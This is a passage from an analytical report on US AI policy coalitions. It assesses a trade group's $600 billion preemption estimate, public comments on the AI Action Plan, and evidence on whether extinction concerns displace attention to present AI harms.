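Free-market groups and large companies welcomed the plan. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* praised it, and Kaplan called the announcement "incredibly important", according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*.

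### Where the $600 billion comes from

In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that a federal law overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA is a trade group that, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. S&P Global (2025) repeated the figure as President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz pressed for a moratorium on state rules.

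The smaller part, $39 billion, would come from cheaper contracts. The government spends about $1.3 trillion a decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. Wagener cites CCIA's own research that workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and assumes that uniform rules would raise the use of AI by 20%. Multiplying the two gives 3%, or $39 billion of the $1.3 trillion.

He offers no source for the 20%, and he assumes that contractors would pass on the whole saving. His multiplication also works only if an extra fifth of all the contractors' work moves to AI. If 40% of the work would have used AI anyway and uniform rules raised that share by a fifth, to 48%, only an extra 8% of the work would move to AI, and the saving would be about $16 billion.

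The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise national output by 1.5% by 2035. He phases the gain in evenly over ten years, from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, for a total of about $3.2 trillion. The federal government usually collects 17.3% of output in tax, which gives $561 billion.

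Penn Wharton's 1.5% forecast covers AI's entire effect on the economy. Wagener credits all of it to preemption, which implies that AI would add nothing to American output through 2035 if states kept their laws. His other claims do not support this. He writes only that state rules would push "most" of the benefits beyond 2035, and in his procurement estimate he assumes that AI use would rise by only 20% without the state laws. The workers whose 15% gain he cites also achieved it while states were passing 131 AI laws in a single year.

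Keeping his other numbers and changing only this assumption gives very different totals:

| Effect of state laws without preemption | Federal tax revenue gained by preemption, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| They cancel every gain from AI (Wagener's calculation) | $561 billion |
| They cancel half of the gains | About $280 billion |
| They delay every gain by one year | About $97 billion |
| They hold gains down by a sixth, so that removing them raises AI use by 20% | About $94 billion |
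| They cancel 1% of the gains | About $6 billion |

If Wagener had used his own 20% in both parts, the total would be about $133 billion, less than a quarter of the published figure. He was cautious in choosing the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on growth. But doubling the forecast would only double the result, while changing the share he credits to preemption can move it anywhere from zero to $561 billion.

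Wagener's earlier estimate shows how much the result depends on the method. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025) put the saving at up to $269 billion, less than half the later total. It assumed a larger gain for each worker (25%) and faster growth from AI (0.4 percentage points a year) than the later estimate did. His total was still lower because he counted each year's extra growth only once instead of letting it accumulate. Neither estimate subtracts the cost of harms that state laws might prevent, such as fraud or wrongful rejections.

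There is little independent evidence on what AI rules cost companies, partly because Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) puts the size of the AI-governance industry at $227 million, while Wagener's table implies a loss about 200 times as large in 2026 alone. The comparison is rough because the industry's sales exclude what companies spend on their own staff and lose on products they decide not to launch, but those omissions would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

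Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is a better guide to what broad rules do. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors a week after enforcement began. Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, so the market became more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained market share. This supports a16z's warning about incumbents. The overall effects had faded by the end of the year, but they lasted among advertising vendors. Privacy rules differ from AI rules, but the episode suggests that compliance costs are real and fall unevenly. It does not support the idea that they would stop a technology from spreading for a decade.

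### Who should do the accelerating

Accelerators agree that AI should be developed faster but disagree about whom the government should help. The partners at a16z speak for start-ups, which they call "Little Tech", and say that start-ups made all the recent cutting-edge AI products. But ethics-activists point out that the best-known start-ups depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computers and money. Ramaswamy and colleagues want public money to give small developers computing power and data. The French company Mistral went further and asked for antitrust enforcement against the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. The two sides partly overlap, since Andreessen joined Facebook's board in 2008 and a16z has invested in Mistral.

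They also differ over open models. Meta told the White House that restricting them would let Chinese companies set the world's standards. One of the plan's arguments for open models is that a hospital could run one on its own machines without sending patient records to a vendor. But a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Newton notes that researchers have used Meta's Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, asked the government to test powerful models that appear on the open internet, foreign or domestic. OpenAI said that the world needs both open and closed models.

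Accelerators disagree most deeply about the role of the state. TechFreedom, a libertarian think tank, wants officials to enforce existing law, write no special rules for AI and respect free speech. That position is hard to reconcile with the plan's demand that developers who sell language models to the government prove them free of "ideological bias". Lehane wants much more from Washington, including a sovereign wealth fund, government guarantees, tax credits and loans for data centres. He would also use the Defense Production Act to give data centres high priority for turbines and transformers. Andreessen's manifesto lists central planning as an enemy. By that standard OpenAI's proposals are suspect, and so, to a lesser degree, is his own firm's request for a national institute to supply start-ups with computing power.

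### Who gains and who pays

Critics say that the argument for faster development serves investors. a16z discloses in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) that its funds hold stakes in numerous AI developers. The firm also finances Leading the Future, a political committee that spends heavily on elections. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) objects that Andreessen presents a political programme as though it were simply a description of progress.

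An accelerator can reply that every coalition has interests, including the charities and auditors who depend on public worry about AI, and that arguments should be judged on their merits. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while everyone else receives the rest. The estimate covers the American economy in the second half of the twentieth century, and a few firms that control chips and data might keep more. It is also an average. The patient who benefits from a new drug is usually not the applicant whom a faulty filter rejects, so a large total gain does not compensate the applicant.

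The accelerators' case is weakest on what happens to that applicant. Google told the White House that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models, and should instead give those customers documents about training and human oversight. This makes sense when a hospital group ignores a clear warning, but less sense when the fault lies in the model, because only the developer can inspect it. Lehane went further, proposing that companies that voluntarily share information with the government receive liability protections and an exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models.

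If Congress granted both requests, people injured by such a system would have to rely largely on federal law, while the administration is reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's cases for theories of liability that burden AI. Ramaswamy and colleagues want the government to punish harm instead of regulating development, but that approach is reasonable only if authorities are still willing to punish harm.

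## Companies and movements that do not fit the four coalitions

OpenAI asked the White House for lighter regulation and for public loans, so even the accelerator label fits it only in part. Its letter was one of 10,068 comments that the White House published in April 2025, after asking the public what should go into the AI Action Plan. The comments are a good test of the four labels because companies, civil-rights groups and private citizens all answered the same request within a few weeks. The labels work for organisations that exist to promote a cause, but they work badly for large companies, which often side with a coalition on one question and with its opponents on another. They also work badly for most of the individuals who wrote in, whose main complaint was about copyright.

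### Six worldviews in 10,068 comments

Carvão and colleagues started with six worldviews from their earlier paper. Two of these have no counterpart among the four coalitions. They read 45 comments closely and also had a language model give every comment a primary and a secondary worldview.

| Worldview | What comes first | Examples from the close reading | Nearest coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed and light regulation | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, True Ventures | AI accelerators |
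| Responsible AI advocate | Fair, well-documented systems | IBM, Microsoft, Intel | Ethics-pragmatists |
| Safety advocate | Preventing catastrophe | Anthropic, Intel | X-risk advocates |
| Public interest AI | Rights, consent and redress | Leadership Conference, Electronic Frontier Foundation | Both ethics coalitions |
| Open AI innovator | Models and data anyone can use | Meta, IBM, US Chamber of Commerce | None |
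| National security hawk | Advantage over rival states | Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft | None |

Meta, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Intel and Anthropic each appear twice. Carvão and colleagues asked for two labels because they had noticed that many comments mixed several views.

Before sorting the full set of comments, the researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models' classifications matched about 99% of the time for type of organisation and about 85% of the time for worldview. The researchers chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, added rules for ambiguous cases, and instructed it to discard vague or off-topic comments. It discarded 485, leaving 9,583. Of these, 16 came from "Big Tech", 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", which included everyone else, even JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo.

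Nearly all the technology companies wanted the United States to lead in AI, but they disagreed about how. Frontier laboratories and internet platforms leaned towards acceleration, and venture capital firms did so even more strongly, but older suppliers of business technology did not. Smaller companies varied. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, argued for open models, while the security company CrowdStrike warned that AI was giving unskilled hackers the abilities of hostile states. Anthropic was almost alone in putting safety first. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination, whereas civil-rights groups and academic centres asked for bias audits, public oversight and legal redress.

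The close reading is good evidence of what these organisations requested in public. The counts for the full set are less reliable. If the two models disagreed on 15% of all 9,583 comments, about 1,440 labels would be in doubt, more than five times the number of comments from technology companies. The added rules may have reduced the disagreement, but Carvão and colleagues do not report a second comparison. They corrected a few errors by hand but do not report having people label a sample independently. With only 16 comments from Big Tech, changing one label moves that group's result by about six percentage points.

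Some of the findings also follow from Gemini's instructions, which were to prefer the label "public interest" for comments about rights, consent or creative access, and "national security hawk" for comments that stressed American leadership in a global race. A start-up founder who wanted fewer rules in order to beat China could therefore receive the same label as a retired general who wanted tighter export controls. One discarded comment called AI a scam that "has no place in the future of America". Dropping such comments is reasonable for a study of policy proposals, but it makes the public look more willing to negotiate than it is.

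The people who commented chose to do so, so the comments are not the representative snapshot of American opinion that Carvão and colleagues call them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 comments from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals, and found that nearly all the individuals raised copyright. "Civil society" in the Harvard study therefore consists mostly of private citizens whose main grievance is copyright.

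Labels can also be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) examines 348 respondents to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation who had both filled in a questionnaire and submitted a text. A language model scored each text for concern about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs gave almost identical scores, but the scores barely correlated with the same respondents' questionnaire answers (0.03 to 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match).

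Part of that gap comes from the design, because the model recorded whether a text discussed a risk, while the questionnaire measured how worried the respondent was. But the gap also varied by type of respondent. On a standardised scale, business associations scored about one point higher in their texts than in their answers, and public authorities scored about 0.7 points lower. The study used a different model and different texts, so it does not show that Gemini mislabelled the American comments, but it does suggest that a company's comment is best read as the position the company wants officials to see.

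### Hawks, Anthropic and the contest with China

National security hawks treat AI as a source of military and economic power. Hausenloy (2025), an independent researcher writing in UnHerd, divides them into those who would "Accelerate America" and those who would "Obstruct China". The first group wants faster permits and fewer rules, and thinks enforcing creators' copyright helps Chinese competitors. Some of its members might support a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligent AI. The second group wants export controls, government security tests and secrecy about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In its most extreme version, the United States would limit its own work on superintelligence in exchange for an agreement with inspections, which is close to MIRI's treaty.

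Hausenloy thinks officials lean towards obstruction as they become more afraid of AI itself. His article is commentary and does not count how many officials hold each view. Still, the division explains why Meta and Anthropic could both cite national security while asking for opposite policies. Meta told the White House that export controls on open model weights would weaken the United States, and Anthropic asked for restrictions on some of them. Hawks therefore side with the accelerators on permits and regulation, and with X-risk advocates on testing and chips. They have less in common with the ethics coalitions, whose comments mostly rejected national security as the main way to think about AI.

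Accelerators also talk about China, so a better test of a China hawk is whether they would accept a rule that costs American companies money. In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip. A hawk by this test would welcome that, while Nvidia has lobbied against export controls.

Anthropic took positions from three coalitions in a single letter in March 2025. It wrote that, if there were evidence of critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems". This is an X-risk position, which Amodei's later proposals took much further. The letter also asked for stricter chip controls and for agreements with countries where chip smuggling is likely, as an obstructionist hawk would. Like accelerators, Anthropic asked for large investment in energy, forecasting that by 2027 training a single frontier model would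 need about five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* pointed out that the usual camps leave out the heads of the leading laboratories, who fear an AI catastrophe but are keen to build the technology anyway. The commenter suggested that these leaders agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI about how dangerous AI is but disagree about how hard the danger is to avoid. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina offer a less flattering reading, in which Anthropic emphasises catastrophic risk while presenting its own safety framework as a model for others. Both could be true, and a sincere company would publicise its framework just as a cynical one would. It is more informative to look at whom Anthropic's preferred policies would burden. Chip controls mainly affect Nvidia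 and Chinese laboratories. Compulsory testing would burden Anthropic as well as its competitors, so its support for testing is somewhat better evidence of conviction.

### Open models and business software

Developers of open models use arguments from most of the four coalitions. Meta wrote in its letter that open models lower prices and let developers use AI without owning the computers needed to train a large model. This resembles the ethics-activists' complaint about concentration, although Meta is one of the companies they would like to break up. IBM argued, as ethics-pragmatists do, that when more people can inspect a model, they find more of its biases and security flaws. Both companies opposed heavy restrictions on open models, as accelerators would.

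Support for openness also crosses party lines. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, Rinehart (2024) noted an "odd alignment of interests" among J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator; Lina Khan, then the Democratic chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and a Commerce Department agency. All three favoured open source because it helps competition. In *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan*, Public Knowledge asked for an open and competitive market and warned against one "dominated by Big Tech".

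The agreement covers access and little else. A hospital group that downloads a free model can use it just as easily to score job applicants, who have no more say than before. The hospital group may also have to rent computers from Amazon or Microsoft to run the model. X-risk advocates and obstructionist hawks disagree with the open-model developers about publishing the weights, which is irreversible.

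IBM and Microsoft mostly sell AI to other organisations, whose trust they need. Microsoft told the White House that people must trust both the technology and the organisations using it, and asked for proper funding for NIST. IBM wanted rules aimed at the riskiest uses, with separate duties for those who develop a system and those who use it. It preferred voluntary impact assessments to compulsory outside audits. Workday, which Derek Mobley is suing over its screening software, said NIST had made it the first case study of a company adopting NIST's risk framework.

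These companies agree with the pragmatists about what a careful organisation should do, but with the accelerators about whether the law should require it. Under IBM's approach, the hospital group could choose whether to assess if its software penalises career gaps. These vendors still differ from the venture capital firms. True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups", while IBM recommended that companies carry them out. Johnson & Johnson, which buys AI instead of selling it, took a similar position to the vendors. It said that regulation has a key role in transparent use, but asked for voluntary standards.

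### Writers, artists and the populist right

Individuals who wrote about copyright mostly objected that AI companies had trained their models on books, pictures and recordings without permission. Gemini found no valid second worldview in 463 of the civil society comments, and Carvão and colleagues report that the dominant theme in these was theft of creative work. Some called for a halt to AI development. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Paul McCartney had submitted or signed a comment.

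Creators in Britain protested in similar numbers when the government consulted on copyright and AI. According to *Dream machine* (2026), only 3% of respondents supported the government's preferred option, and AI developers and large technology companies were heavily represented in that group. Opponents included writers, musicians and photographers, as well as people outside the creative industries who did not want companies training on their blogs or family photographs.

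Creators agree with the ethics-pragmatists on the law, because they want courts and officials to enforce a right that already exists, and with the ethics-activists on consent. Some want AI development to stop, as MIRI does, though very few of them give extinction as the reason. The creators' alliance with the activists could break down over payment, which many authors would understandably accept. If a court required licences that cost $50 million a year, Google could pay and a small open-model project could not, so a victory for authors might strengthen the companies that activists most want to weaken.

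Creators did not get what they wanted from the Action Plan. IAPP found no mention of copyright in it, and President Trump said on its release that enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the plan and concluded that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns and represented those of individuals less. This does not prove that the companies' letters changed anything, because the government's request for comments already aimed to remove burdens on private companies, according to NITRD, the federal office that published the comments.

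The comments poorly represent conservative critics of AI companies. According to IAPP, only a few commenting organisations prioritised "woke AI", yet the White House made it a central concern of the plan. According to Hausenloy, the populist right had little presence in formal policy work in April 2025 but a large one in the media that Trump's voters follow. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson, for example, asked on Joe Rogan's podcast why people should not "just blow up the data centers".

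Hausenloy finds two overlapping groups behind this. Religious traditionalists object to building "machine gods", which they compare to the Tower of Babel. Workers hurt by free trade fear that automation will hurt them again, and the think tank American Compass argues on their behalf for AI that strengthens the middle class. He expected both groups to accept more government intervention as AI improved, including human oversight, taxes on computing and rules that favour unions.

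If he is right, these conservatives would join the ethics-activists on jobs and the power of technology companies, and the X-risk advocates on superintelligence. If the motives he describes extend to local politics, many of the Republicans who oppose data centres are already conservatives of this kind. But few would accept the activists' account of race and policing. They would probably also side with the accelerators against the fairness testing that pragmatists want, because many regard it as political bias.

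### Sorting positions instead of people

In a 2023 debate on AI and existential risk, part of Canada's Munk Debates series, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, two scientists worried about extinction, argued against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. LeCun thought engineers would solve AI's problems, while Mitchell thought job losses and disinformation mattered more than extinction. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* argues from this event that there are three camps, and that on almost every question two of them unite against the third. LeCun would have stood alone if the question had been whether regulation is a bigger threat than its absence, and Mitchell would have if it had been whether human-level AI was likely within five years.

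A British parliamentary report warned that large AI companies might capture their regulators, and cited both a16z and the Open Markets Institute, a leading critic of corporate concentration, in support. Mehlman and Perault (2024) discuss this example in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* and call both organizations "AI regulation skeptics". (Perault later co-wrote a16z's submission to the White House.) The label overstates what the two share. Both think large companies may write the rules to suit themselves, but the Open Markets Institute wants much stronger action against monopolies, while a16z mainly wants officials to leave developers alone.

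The four names describe an organisation's position on a particular question more accurately than they describe the organisation itself. Suppose Congress considered a bill that required tests of frontier models, overrode state AI laws and made developers pay for copyrighted training data. Judging by their 2025 comments, Anthropic would support the tests, Meta would support overriding state laws, and newspaper publishers and artists would support the payments. Assigning Meta or the artists to a fixed camp would not show where they stood on the other two provisions.

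Carvão and colleagues found that companies' requests varied with their business model, size and commercial advantage. A company's products often predict its next request better than its stated worldview does. The fixed coalition labels remain useful for MIRI and the AI Now Institute, which each exist to promote one account of what is wrong with AI.

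## Does concern about extinction displace concern about present harms?

The three coalitions that criticise the AI industry can often agree on a single provision, such as compulsory outside audits, but an old accusation makes it harder for them to back joint bills. Many ethics-pragmatists and ethics-activists say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay about the editorial, The Washington Post followed a week later with an article that called the danger "purely hypothetical". Talk of extinction probably doesn't distract the public from present harms, and it hasn't been shown to divert research from them. On whether it distracts legislators, both sides rely on a handful of cases.

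### Three claims in one accusation

The critics make three claims that need different kinds of evidence. They say that people who hear about extinction worry less about biased or faulty systems, that researchers and funders neglect those systems to study how to control future ones, and that legislators spend their limited time on machines that do not exist yet. Each claim compares what happened with what would have happened without the talk of extinction, so showing that extinction gets a lot of attention is not enough. For example, a newspaper could make room for ten articles about extinction by dropping ten about football, without reducing its coverage of biased résumé filters.

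Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make one of the most careful cases that concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation that investigates automated decisions, and they accept that long-term risks matter. They object to the common longtermist practice of setting priorities by multiplying the chance of an outcome by the number of people it would affect.

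Suppose a safety project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and the future could hold a trillion people. On paper, the project saves a million lives. Enforcing the law on hiring software might get 50,000 applicants a fair hearing, which looks trivial by comparison, although nobody can check the one-in-a-million figure. Loi and colleagues say the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other, but not while one side uses a calculation that will always override the other's concerns. They add that the calculation has no place for rights and favours dangers with short, easily modelled causes. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a later catastrophe, but longtermists give this chain of events much less attention. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the social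 and political effects of today's AI could worsen other existential risks. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how likely these effects are.

The objection fits longtermists better than X-risk advocates in general. If Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years were right, the expected deaths among people alive today would be about 800 million, even without counting future generations. The dispute would then be about whether the 10% means anything, and Loi and colleagues think such figures are only opinions about an event without precedent.

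They also suspect that companies like the subject because a firm can fund research on superintelligence without changing any product it sells this year. But the opposite argument can be just as convenient for a company. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. This position suited Meta, which opposed restrictions on powerful open models.

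### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the accusation out as a formal argument. The first premise lists four effects of talking about extinction:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies steer the debate towards future risks.
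4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They find only weak support for the first three effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than concern about extinction does, and it also explains why that concern grew. Executives had influence in Washington long before anyone there discussed superintelligence, and executives in industries such as tobacco and energy usually played down risks. A company that frightened legislators about its future products might also face stricter rules on its current ones.

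They concede that talk of extinction could cause some distraction. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend a budget on cleaning the training data, while one worried about loss of control might consider that useless. But they argue that attention is not fixed, and that worry about one danger may draw people's attention to others.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the paper is not neutral. Some of its evidence is also out of date. In January 2025 Swoboda and colleagues could say there was little sign of companies framing the debate around future risks. By September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories were publicly discussing how fast frontier AI should advance. The paper's doubts about cause and effect still stand, but they also apply to its own argument. Swoboda and colleagues point out that organisations working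 on AI ethics still receive funding, but those organisations might have received more without the talk of extinction.

### What the public worries about

The claim that concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms is easiest to test among the public, because researchers can decide at random who reads about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style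 consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the average ratings. A dagger marks changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses tested.

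| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28† | | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18† | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but no less inclined to think it could cause immediate harm. In the first study, the headlines increased both beliefs. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

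Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 favours the accusation, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3 deserves more weight because it had more participants, and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its published figures imply an effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. Reading a few headlines about extinction may therefore slightly reduce concern about present harms, but a large effect is unlikely.

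X-risk advocates have sometimes claimed more than this. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. People can give both kinds of risk higher ratings, but they have limited time to act on them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

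Another limitation of Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is that participants saw only five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. The attendees chose to come and were already far more worried than most people, and the survey did not track their concern about present harms. Still, the result suggests that one evening event can change opinion much more than a few headlines, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a full lecture or a book.

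### Which messages move people

Some campaigners worried about catastrophe have concluded that extinction is a poor subject for a mass campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give three psychological reasons in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

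An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes (jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk). Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling, so nobody could call everything important. Each person saw each message about three times. If 1,000 people saw a message, and 400 chose it as most compelling and 150 as least, its net score would be 25%. Statistical models refine this count.

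Messages about jobs came first and those about children also did well, while existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Campaigners can use the result to choose among these messages, but not to judge whether anyone would act on them, because in a forced choice some theme has to come last even if every message is persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues are also campaigners, and two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, a charity that promotes public engagement on AI.

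If most people find extinction the least compelling subject, it is unlikely to be crowding out their worries about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will make AI a political issue and so create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. An ethics-activist could reasonably object that campaigners who use layoffs to get people interested in something else may lose interest in layoffs once they have their law on frontier models.

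Campaigners have also circulated the claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, which they attribute to the Seismic foundation. The foundation announced its survey of more than 10,000 people in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Four months later, Trippenbach and colleagues cited that survey along with other polls and wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. The two claims cannot both describe the same measure of opinion. Different questions might explain the gap, because many more people will say they are concerned about something than will pick it from a list of their main concerns. The 67% and 36% figures are not reliable evidence of a fall until someone traces them to the same question asked in both years.

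Seismic's 2025 survey also found that people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. AI may rank higher now. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll in rich and emerging economies that ranked AI as a greater concern than immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The two polls offered different lists of problems, so the comparison is rough.

### Whether research has shifted

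AI researchers work in separate groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as a mix of the two. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

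The main measure is homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people in the same field. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo work on safety and have all written papers with one another, which makes three links. Dev, Eve and Finn work on ethics, and Eve has written with both Dev and Finn, which makes two more. If Cleo and Dev also write a paper together, five of the six links are within a field, so homophily is 83%. If all six people had chosen co-authors at random, the expected figure would be about 40%.

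Roytburg and Miller's figure for the real network is 83.1%. They report lower figures for safety researchers' links alone (73.5%) and ethics researchers' links alone (68.2%). The figures for each field are also lower in the example (75% and 67%), because the link between Cleo and Dev lowers both but is counted only once in the total.

The separation is greater than chance would produce, but it is easy to exaggerate. About 51% of the authors in the network had published on both subjects, and the 83.1% figure depends on how one treats their links. Leaving these authors out, for example, would remove most of the people who connect the fields. Roytburg and Miller stress that the connections are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the top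 1% still lay on 52.9% of those paths. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore arises because some researchers have far more co-authors than others, and it would exist without any quarrel between the fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Some subjects appeared in only one field, such as access to redress in ethics and AI systems that improve themselves in safety. But the fields also shared many subjects, including how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and how to give a system the right values. If the hospital group's software rejects an applicant, an ethics researcher may want an explanation she can use to challenge the decision, while a safety researcher may want to look inside the model to see whether it is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Both could use some of the same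 mathematical tools, so money spent by one field may help the other.

The fields seldom discuss each other, however. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. It placed 95.4% of papers in a category they call disengagement. Only 32 papers were openly hostile, 26 of them from ethics, while 59 tried to connect the fields. The exact counts are uncertain, because human checkers initially agreed only moderately with the model, and agreement improved after they considered its reasons and revisited their own scores. The low level of contact is probably real, but much of it may be ordinary specialisation, since someone who writes about bias in credit scores has little need to discuss extinction.

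These figures don't show that research on one subject has grown at the expense of the other, since two fields can remain separate while both expand. Testing that would require following people and grants over time, to see whether doctoral students who might have studied discrimination now choose alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and whether departments that hire safety researchers stop hiring others.

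The accusation of displacement is most plausible when it concerns money. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has directed to safety research focused on alignment. Whether this displaced other AI research depends on what the funder would otherwise have supported. It also funds global health, so the alternative to an alignment grant may have been malaria nets rather than a study of hiring software. Displacement is more likely with public money already set aside for AI research. Britain's AI Security Institute backs an alignment research fund with other governments, companies and philanthropists, and the British government could have spent its share on present harms. Settling the question would require the budgets from before and after such decisions and the applications that funders rejected.

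### What legislators do with their time

There is even less evidence about legislators. In the critics' best-known example, Loi and colleagues report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement gave a funder of AI safety access to an influential office, which is a legitimate concern, but it does not show that Heinrich neglected anything as a result. He had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which more simply explains his selection. One of the nine forums the four senators then held was about doomsday scenarios, and others covered work, elections and privacy.

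Swoboda and colleagues give examples that count against displacement. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks, partly because it ignored the dangers of smaller, specialised models. Later events look more mixed. In 2025 California adopted SB 53, a weaker law on catastrophic risks, and in 2026 Colorado dropped its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Concern about extinction had no obvious part in Colorado's decision, which followed industry pressure and a lawsuit from xAI, so the two events are weak evidence of displacement.

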